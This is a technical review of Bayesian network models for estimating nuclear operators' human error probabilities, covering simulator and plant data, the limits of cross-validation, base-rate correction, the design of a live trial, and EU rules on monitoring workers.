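One step in diagnosis and response planning accounts for 86% of the total HEP, and another has an HEP of zero. Nelson and colleagues point out that the total falls within the uncertainty range from an international study of HRA methods. They also acknowledge that crews might perform better or worse in a real control room, where the plant is at stake.

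The Halden crews' loss of feedwater scenario tested the same action, and SPAR-H put its HEP at 0.001. The conditions differed, because the Halden case assumes that the crew shuts the reactor down by hand before it trips automatically, and Nelson's assumes that it does not. The four crews' successes could not distinguish an HEP of 0.001 from one of 0.0613, because even at the higher figure all four would succeed 78% of the time.

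### Records that only partly match the network

Pooling data from similar conditions would give each estimate more data to draw on. The NRC's analysts do this by assuming that different tasks have similar failure rates under similar conditions. The data that Nelson and colleagues analysed give some reason to be cautious about that assumption. One combination of conditions for diagnosis and planning had eight failures in 31 attempts, all from two simulation scenarios. Another had seven in 1,590. The difference may be due to the conditions, or to one unusually difficult task that the recorded factors do not describe.

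When a network uses different factors from the database, a record may not clearly match one combination of the network's factors. *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models* (Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth, 2017) proposes counting such records in part. If a SACADA record has a 60% chance of matching a combination, and the crew failed, it adds 0.6 of a failure and 0.6 of an attempt. If the prior is equivalent to one failure in ten attempts, the HEP rises from 0.10 to 1.6 / 10.6 = 0.15. Counting the whole record would give 0.18, and discarding it would leave the HEP at 0.10.

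They demonstrate their network on one type of error, misreading critical data. The network gives an HEP even when some or all of the conditions are unknown. The HEP is 0.01 when nothing is known, 0.00005 when every condition is favourable and 0.5 when every condition is unfavourable. In one case with six of the ten conditions known, it is 0.002. These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for real crews, because they come from a survey of three experts, an existing HRA method and artificial data.

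The University of Maryland team planned a more ambitious network, with a graph based on research in psychology. Arrows would run from the performance shaping factors (PSFs) through mental failure mechanisms to errors. The team would take the priors from an existing HRA method and update them with SACADA data. It drew graphs for failures to detect or notice something, but calculated no HEPs. It lacked some of the prior information and had to translate over 200 SACADA entries into its own list of factors. The draft graphs also leave out the links between PSFs, and the team says the graphs need revision before use.

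The translation involves a lot of judgement. The report by Groth and colleagues contains two drafts of it, which differ in places. One treats a "novel" situation as poor familiarity, and the other treats it as good familiarity. Both treat normal and extensive communication as the same condition, so a network built on either would lose that distinction.

### HuREX and recent data releases

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has a database called HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction). The institute's HRA specialists review videos and simulator logs themselves and divide each run into small steps, such as checking a value or moving to the next instruction. This should make the coding more consistent than in SACADA, but takes more expert time. The table for one digital reactor design, the APR1400, had 45,000 rows when Kim and colleagues described it. Many rows come from the same run,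 so they are not independent tests of how crews behave.

Kim and colleagues apply HuREX using decision trees and summary statistics instead of a Bayesian network. They assume that the plant has the same procedures and displays as the simulator, and that an analyst will adjust the HEP if these differ. They also give operators no credit for actions outside the procedures unless training has made those actions routine.

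The NRC has released part of the SACADA data, so outside researchers can now use it. The release has records up to March 2019, in five spreadsheets that cover detecting alarms, reading meters, diagnosis, decisions and actions. The newest publications concern IDHEAS-DATA, a wider NRC database of human reliability data. The NRC published it in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) followed in July. The NRC also asked Idaho National Laboratory to re-examine earlier studies for data on fully digital control rooms, in order to update a related method, IDHEAS-ECA. That method supports regulatory decisions, so this work is still offline.

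### Four networks and an offshore evacuation

Few researchers have compared HRA networks on the same data. *A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability* (Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini, 2020) does so with 129 records from a virtual evacuation of an offshore platform. Each record contains three conditions (visibility, the complexity of the situation and the type of training) and whether the participant failed in any of three ways: taking longer than a benchmark time to evacuate, spending too long backtracking or being injured by a hazard.

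The comparison covers four networks of three kinds. Two follow fixed rules, from SPAR-H and from CREAM, the older method behind the accident database. A third learns all its tables from the data. The fourth is a hybrid based on SLIM, the success likelihood index method. It rates each condition as 7 (good) or 3 (bad), takes a weighted average and converts this index into an HEP:

log₁₀(HEP) = a × index + b

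The weights and the constants a and b come from the data. For evacuation time, 55% of participants failed in the best conditions and 91% in the worst, and the formula interpolates between these two values. Nobody was injured in the best conditions, so Abrishami and colleagues assumed an HEP of one in a million for injury in those conditions.

| | Observed failure rate | Learned from data | SLIM hybrid | SPAR-H | CREAM |
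|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation time | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Backtracking | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Exposure to hazard | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Overall error | | 0.065 | 0.157 | 0.430 | 0.790 |

The overall error is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. The learned network has the lowest error, but its training data included the failure rates it was estimating.

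The SPAR-H result depends mostly on how Abrishami and colleagues handled missing information. They had no data on five of the eight SPAR-H factors, so they treated the levels of each of those factors as equally likely. That gives inadequate time a probability of one in five and unfitness for duty one in three, and either sets the HEP to 1. The chance that at least one applies is 1 − (4/5 × 2/3) = 0.47, which accounts for most of the 0.57. Groth and Swiler had given inadequate time and unfitness for duty a probability of one in a million each. Abrishami and colleagues also quote nominal HEPs ten times lower than Groth and Swiler's and reverse the rule for choosing between the two SPAR-H formulas. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about SPAR-H itself.

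The two rule-based networks were also at a disadvantage because they give all three tasks the same HEP when the conditions are the same. With a single HEP for all three tasks, the overall error could not have been below 0.42, so SPAR-H's 0.430 is close to the lowest error such a model can reach.

### What cross-validation leaves untested

Abrishami and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation to test how the networks would perform on new data. They divided the records into four equal parts, fitted the networks to three, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The average overall error on the training parts was 0.74 for CREAM, 0.34 for SPAR-H and 0.13 for the SLIM hybrid. The learned network had the lowest training error, but its error rose considerably on the test parts, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns. The hybrid's error barely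 changed, so Abrishami and colleagues rate it best, particularly when data are scarce.

This is reasonable evidence that a few fixed rules help when there are only 129 records. However, each test part has only about 32. If the true failure rate for backtracking is 0.74, the observed rate in a group that size typically differs from it by about 0.06, so even a perfect model would show some error.

The test also compares only the average failure rate for each task. A model that ignored visibility, complexity and training, and repeated the failure rate from the training parts, would have no training error and would probably do well on the test parts. The comparison therefore does not measure whether a network can distinguish dangerous conditions from safe ones, which a supervisor needs to know.

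All four parts also come from the same virtual platform, so anything the runs share, such as the benchmark times or the participants' knowledge that the fire cannot hurt them, affects the training and test records equally. If people in a simulator fail 20% of the time, a network that estimates 0.20 will pass every round of cross-validation, even if the failure rate in a real evacuation is 5% or 60%. Abrishami and colleagues caution against applying their results to other settings and suggest repeating the comparison with SACADA.

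HRA researchers disagree about how much this matters for nuclear crews. In the Halden study, Groth and colleagues assume that operators respond to the same PSFs in the same way in a simulator and in a real event, so an HEP estimated in the simulator also applies to a real event under the same conditions. Chang and Franklin add a final step in which analysts adjust simulator HEPs for differences in stress, crew composition and the criteria for success. Cross-validation cannot show how large that adjustment should be, because none of the test records comes from a real event.

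## Do simulator results hold for working crews and live plants?

The formaldehyde network was fitted to data from volunteers, mostly students, who had trained for less than an hour. Installing it in a working plant means assuming that its results also hold for licensed operators, full-size control rooms, real faults and live data. Any one of these assumptions could fail even if the others held. Researchers have tested the assumption about licensed operators fairly well but have hardly tested the one about live data.

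### Students and licensed operators

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want to know how far student data can replace operator data, because licensed operators are expensive and hard to recruit. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, compared 20 nuclear engineering students with 20 professionals from Korean plants, 19 of them licensed. Each person worked alone on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that runs on a laptop, and completed three normal scenarios and three with a fault. The researchers counted errors by the rules of HuREX, the Korean simulator database, including errors the person later corrected.

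The students made 78 errors in 8,307 opportunities (0.94%) and the operators made 54 in 8,368 (0.65%). *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) adds results from the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which has more complicated systems and procedures. On the CNS, the students made 86 errors in 9,048 opportunities (0.95%) and the operators made 28 in 9,360 (0.30%). The students' error rate was about 1.5 times the operators' on the simpler simulator and 3.2 times on the CNS, so no single factor converts student error rates into operator error rates.

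For a Bayesian network, it matters even more whether the same signs go with errors in both groups. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, calculated how several measures correlated with the error rate in the Rancor experiment:

| Measure | Students | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload | 0.49 | 0.17 |
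| Self-rated situation awareness | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Control actions per task | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Time per task | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Eye fixations per task | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blink rate | 0.05 | −0.11 |

The first three correlations for students are statistically significant, and none of those for operators are. A network trained on the students' data would therefore treat high workload as a strong sign of error, though it was a weak sign at best for the operators. Park and colleagues suggest that the task put the students under pressure while the operators had a comfortable workload. If so, workload might also predict operators' errors in a more demanding scenario. The operators also made fewer errors, which makes any correlation harder to detect. A rough new calculation suggests that the difference between 0.49 and 0.17 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.006), but it assumes that each person's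 six runs are independent, which they are not.

A computer could record the last four measures without asking anyone, but none of them was clearly related to errors among operators. This is discouraging for live monitoring, although the study tested only simple correlations and did not include the number of alarms, which was the formaldehyde network's best input.

### From a laptop to a full-size control room

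The next table compares five types of task in the simplified simulators and the full-scope ones in HuREX. The percentages were calculated for this report by combining the published counts of omissions and commissions.

| Task | Students, Rancor | Operators, Rancor | Operators, CNS | Operators, full-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an indicator | 6 of 1,370 (0.4%) | 0 of 1,417 | 10 of 1,786 (0.6%) | 19 of 9,572 (0.2%) |
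| Move to another step of the procedure | 9 of 993 (0.9%) | 15 of 982 (1.5%) | 6 of 3,038 (0.2%) | 4 of 71 (5.6%) |
| Operate a simple control | 2 of 1,342 (0.1%) | 2 of 1,323 (0.2%) | 8 of 1,041 (0.8%) | 37 of 2,762 (1.3%) |
| Set a control to a given value | 23 of 556 (4.1%) | 17 of 565 (3.0%) | 0 of 274 | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
| Keep adjusting a control as the plant responds | 22 of 44 (50%) | 15 of 43 (35%) | 1 of 128 (0.8%) | 29 of 556 (5.2%) |

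Students and operators found the same tasks hard on the Rancor simulator. Error rates differed much more between simulators than between students and operators. Professional operators failed at continuous adjustment 35% of the time on one simulator and 0.8% of the time on another, and failure rates on full-scope simulators fell between the two.

The mix of errors changed too. Omissions outnumbered commissions by 131 to 58 on the full-scope simulators, but on Rancor there were 16 omissions and 38 commissions. Park and colleagues expected few omissions on Rancor because a simple system has fewer steps to forget. Most of the commissions were rule violations, such as going on to the next step before the current one was complete. A network trained on Rancor data would therefore overestimate the share of commissions on a full-scope simulator.

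Overall error rates make Rancor and full-scope simulators look more alike than they are. Operators made errors in 0.65% of opportunities on Rancor and 0.59% on full-scope simulators, but the full-scope figure includes tasks that Rancor cannot reproduce, such as giving instructions to a colleague. Without those tasks, the full-scope rate falls to 0.41%.

Park and colleagues report that error rates for individual tasks differ by up to a factor of about 60. But many of the rates in their table for errors of commission in the full-scope simulator are half what their own counts imply. With the correct values, which are in the 2024 report, the largest factor is about 31.

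The full-scope simulators also had whole crews. Park and colleagues cite 27 information-gathering errors in digital control rooms, and the operator or a colleague corrected 15 of them. Someone working alone on a laptop has no colleague to notice a mistake, so a model of one person's errors may overestimate how often a crew fails.

### What German plant records show

Plant records could show whether estimates from any of these sources hold in real operation, but they rarely include how often staff did a task correctly. In *Verifikation von Zuverlässigkeitsdaten für Personalhandlungen und Datenverbreiterung im Rahmen der PSA*, a study from the German reactor safety organisation GRS, Preischl (2010) started with errors that plants had to report to the authorities, then worked out how many times staff had done the same task under similar conditions.

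For example, before operators lower the coolant level for refuelling, they have to bypass a protection signal with a key switch. If they forget, the emergency cooling signals go off, and the plant has to report it. Fourteen German plants went through this procedure 180 times between 1986 and 1996, and operators forgot the switch twice. The published estimates match the formula

HEP = (errors + 0.5) / (opportunities + 1),

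which gives a human error probability (HEP) of 2.5 / 181 = 0.014.

Preischl compared such estimates with THERP, an American handbook of error probabilities from 1983 that relies heavily on expert judgement and non-nuclear data:

| Error | Errors and opportunities | HEP from plant records | THERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the wrong one of several similar controls | 7 in 4,588 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 to 0.0038 |
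| Skipping a step in a long procedure with boxes to tick | At least 2 in 651 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 |
| Skipping a written step under raised stress | 2 in 180 | 0.014 | 0.0075, or 0.025 without boxes to tick |
| Forgetting a rarely performed step | 1 in 48 | 0.030 | 0.016 to 0.080 for a similar case |
| Forgetting a well-practised step | 1 in 1,470 | 0.0010 | No value |

*Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants* (Preischl and Hellmich, 2016) reports 74 usable HEPs in the project's final count. The THERP handbook has values for 26 of them, and 18 of those agree with the plant data, which is a good result for a handbook of its age. It has no values for the other 48, so an analyst relying on it would have to guess.

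The plant records provide less evidence about the effect of individual conditions. Raised stress multiplied the HEP by 1.2 for forgotten steps and by 3.8 for skipped written steps, compared with 2 to 4 in THERP and 2 in SPAR-H. Each comparison is based on three or four errors. The records also did not confirm THERP's assumption that people confuse controls up to three times as often if the panel has labels but no diagrams or colour coding. The better-designed panels had the higher error rate (0.0023 against 0.0013), though with so few errors this could easily be chance.

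Starting from reported errors probably makes the estimates too high. Suppose staff do a task 1,000 times with a true HEP of 0.0001. There is about a 90% chance that nobody makes the error, in which case the task never enters the study. If one error occurs, the formula gives 0.0015, 15 times the true value. Preischl and Fassmann (2013), in *Quantifizierung der Zuverlässigkeit von Personalhandlungen durch Auswertung der aktuellen deutschen Betriebserfahrung*, partly correct for this by adding 18 error-free samples from a pilot plant to 67 samples with errors.

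Plants do not have to report errors that have no consequences, which also biases the data in the other direction. In one of Preischl's cases, staff forgot to block a valve before a test, and the system pressure pushed it open, which shut down the reactor. The valve was out of adjustment and might have stayed closed if it had been set correctly. Staff may have forgotten to block it on earlier occasions without anyone noticing, which is why the second row of the table says "at least".

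Most of the German tasks are tests, maintenance, start-ups and shutdowns, so the results are good evidence about routine actions but provide little evidence about how a crew would diagnose a serious accident.

### Simulators and plants compared

The few studies that compare simulators with plants mostly do so indirectly. When the NRC was planning early research on operators' response times, it concluded that the main problem was verifying that simulator results applied to real accidents. It hoped that operating records would contain enough data to calibrate the simulator results.

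Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, made a preliminary comparison of how long operators in simulators and in real plants took to make the first correct manual action after something went wrong. Experienced operators were generally faster in the simulator, and their times varied less there.

A network that treats slow responses as a warning sign can overestimate risk if operators respond more slowly in the plant than in the simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful responses in a simulator take 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the network classifies anything over 90 seconds as slow. Only about 2% of successful simulator responses are that slow. If the average in the plant is 90 seconds, half of the successful responses there would be classified as slow, and the network would raise its risk estimate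 for operators who are doing nothing wrong.

Published error counts allow a rough comparison between simulators and live plants. On full-scope simulators, operators used the wrong simple control, or moved it the wrong way, in 3 of 2,762 attempts (0.11%). In the German records, staff operated the wrong one of several similar controls in 7 of 4,588 (0.15%). The similarity is encouraging, but the definitions differ and both counts are small. The omission rates are further apart. Operators failed to operate a simple control in 1.2% of simulator attempts, while German staff skipped a step in a long procedure about 0.3% of the time. One likely reason is that HuREX includes omissions that the crew soon corrected, which a German plant would not have to report.

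Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. About 43% of the events involved a problem with the interface, and the odds of a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events. A new calculation shows that, with so few events, the 95% range for that ratio is at least as wide as about 0.8 to 6.6, so the reports alone are not enough to rule out that there is no link. They then ran simulator tasks and found an overall error rate that matched the pattern in the events. But event reports do not include successes, so this match cannot show that people fail equally often in both settings.

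### No published live test

No published study appears to have run a Bayesian network on a working plant's live logs to predict operators' errors and then checked its predictions. Companies may have tried it without publishing.

None of the closest studies predicted operator errors during live shifts. The formaldehyde network used stored simulator logs, and the grid study by Afzal and colleagues put sensors on operators during live shifts but measured workload instead of predicting errors. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records operators' clicks and cursor movements in a simulated control room and finds the parts of the interface where people make mistakes or take unusually long. Real-time assessment is one of its aims, but the error data come from simulator experiments, and the method is not a Bayesian network.

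### What changes in a working control room

Operators in a simulator session know that something is about to go wrong. The formaldehyde volunteers, for example, faced a fault one minute into each run. An operator on a night shift may have seen nothing unusual for weeks and may at first assume that an alarm is false. This difference probably explains some of the delay that Beare and colleagues found.

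Production pressure is also weaker in a simulator. Shutting down a real reactor can cost a great deal of money and lead to awkward questions, so operators may wait longer before doing it or try to fix the fault first. No control system records this hesitation directly. It would look like a slow response, which in the simulator usually meant that someone had not understood the problem.

Plant logs also differ from simulator logs. A simulator records every action under one consistent name and starts each run in a known state. In a plant, a maintenance team testing a pump can set off twenty alarms that everyone in the control room expects. Two people may use the same login. An operator may also solve a problem by phoning a colleague in the field, which the log doesn't record, so the network would treat a successful response as no response.

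### Warnings when errors are rare

Experimenters choose faults hard enough for a good share of people to fail, because otherwise they would learn little. Volunteers failed in 28% of the formaldehyde runs, whereas in the German records the human error probability for practised or written tasks was mostly between 0.1% and 1%.

This has a large effect on how many warnings are right. The formaldehyde network recognised 77.8% of the failures and wrongly predicted failure in 5.9% of the successful runs. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 alarm events:

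| Failure rate | Failures | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (the experiment) | 2,800 | 2,178 | 425 | 84% |
| 1% | 100 | 78 | 584 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 589 | 1.3% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, there are about 76 false warnings for every correct one. If a plant had 20 such events a day, the supervisor would get a false warning most days and a correct one about every two months.

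Even this is optimistic, because the network's recall of 77.8% came from data on whole runs, and a live version would probably catch fewer failures. A base rate of 0.1% suits everyday alarms, but in a rare and difficult emergency, operators might fail as often as the volunteers did, and most warnings would then be correct.

### Correcting the base rate

If the only difference between two settings is how often people fail, the correction is simple. Bayes' rule in terms of odds (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) is

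odds after the readings = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the readings are in failures than in successes. The correction divides out the old base rate, π, and multiplies by the new one, π′:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose the formaldehyde network gives a risk of 0.60, and the plant's failure rate is 1% instead of 28%:

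1. The network's odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
2. The old base-rate odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.389, and the new ones are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101.
3. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.0101 / 0.389 = 0.039, which is a risk of about 0.04.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the corrected risk is 0.004, and even an output of 0.99 is corrected to only 0.20. The network's output would have to be at least 0.997 for failure to be more likely than not. A plant that corrected its probabilities would therefore also have to lower its alert threshold, or warnings would almost never appear.

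An engineer can make the same correction in the formaldehyde network by changing the outcome's starting probabilities, because the outcome has no parents. In a network with arrows from causes to error, such as SPAR-H's, the base rate depends on all the tables together rather than on a single entry.

Using the network at a plant also requires that plant's own base rate of error. One of the German samples has one error in 440 opportunities, with a published 90% range of 0.0004 to 0.0088. Adjusting the network's output of 0.60 to the low end of that range gives 0.0015, which a supervisor might ignore, while adjusting it to the high end gives 0.033, which a supervisor might act on.

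### What the correction cannot repair

The formula assumes that failures look the same in both settings and that successes do too. The Rancor correlations suggest that this assumption is wrong for students and operators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students have a high workload in 60% of failures and 20% of successes, while for operators the figures are 30% and 25%. The operators fail 1% of the time. A network that has the students' table and the correct base rate gives this risk when workload is high:

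0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.029.

The correct risk for operators is

0.01 × 0.30 / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.25) = 0.012.

The estimate is more than twice the correct value, although the base rate is right. Checking the average would hardly reveal the problem, because the network's estimates average 0.011 over all events, close to the true rate of 0.010. The average is close because its estimates for operators with a normal workload are too low.

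The assumption can also fail if the plant has a different mix of faults from the simulator. Each volunteer in the formaldehyde study faced one easy fault, one medium and one hard. In a plant where nearly all faults are easy, failures and successes would come from a different mix, so the alarm counts and response times associated with each would also differ. The plant would need a base rate for each kind of fault, not just a corrected overall rate, and new tables for any reading whose relationship to failure has changed.

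### A live trial

A convincing trial would begin with the network calculating a risk for every alarm event from the plant's live data, without showing the results to anyone in the control room. The trial team would fix the model, the alert threshold and the definition of failure beforehand, for example "no correct action within five minutes of the alarm". The computer would timestamp and store each estimate before anyone knew the outcome. People who had not seen the estimates would then decide which events were failures.

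The main test would be calibration. If the network gives each of 1,000 events a risk of about 2%, around 20 should end in failure, though the number would usually vary between 11 and 29 by chance alone. The team should check calibration separately for each type of alarm and compare the network with a simple rule that uses only the alarm type, like the scenario-only rule for the formaldehyde data.

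Engineers who tune a network on data from some operators should test it on data from others. They should also test it at a second plant without further changes, because its performance at the plant where they tuned it may depend on that plant's alarm settings.

The system should also log each missing reading and why it is missing, so that the team can check calibration separately for events with and without that reading.

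The trial would need about 66 failures to estimate the share that the network predicts to within ten percentage points. With 20 events a day and a failure rate of 1%, collecting that many would take 11 months. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take nine years, so several plants would have to take part. The network could instead predict something more common, such as late responses, but researchers would then have to show that late responses lead to failures.

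### When operators see the warnings

A network that predicts errors well may still not prevent them. Plants could test whether its warnings help by showing them on randomly chosen shifts and hiding them on the others. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 events with warnings and 4,700 without, or more if the same few crews account for most of the events.

Warnings can also do harm. If 88% of them are false, people will soon stop paying attention and may miss a correct one. A message about the operator's own risk of error is one more thing to read at the busiest moment, so it may be better to show it to the supervisor. Operators could also come to depend on the system, a risk that Mietkiewicz and colleagues saw with the AI adviser. And if operators know that slow acknowledgement raises their score, they may acknowledge alarms without reading them, so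 a quick response in the log would no longer be evidence that they had read the alarm.

Useful warnings also make the network look worse than it is. Suppose that, at the 1% failure rate, supervisors prevent half of the failures the network warns about. In 10,000 events, 39 of the 78 failures it would have caught still happen. The share of warnings followed by a failure drops from 12% to 6%, and the network appears to catch 64% of failures instead of 78%. If engineers retrained it on these records, it would learn that the most dangerous conditions are fairly safe. This is a good reason to finish the silent phase before turning on warnings, and to keep some shifts without them afterwards.

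### The law on monitoring workers

A system that estimates how likely a particular person is to make a mistake also monitors that person at work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, have competent people oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a plant would need to confirm which date is in force. A year-long trial starting in 2027 would run past even the later date.

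Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, this exception does not cover general monitoring of stress levels, so a network that estimates stress from skin conductance could be illegal in a European control room, even if its purpose is to prevent accidents. A network that uses only alarm and action logs would probably avoid the ban, but EU data protection law would still apply, and it usually requires an impact assessment before employees are systematically monitored.
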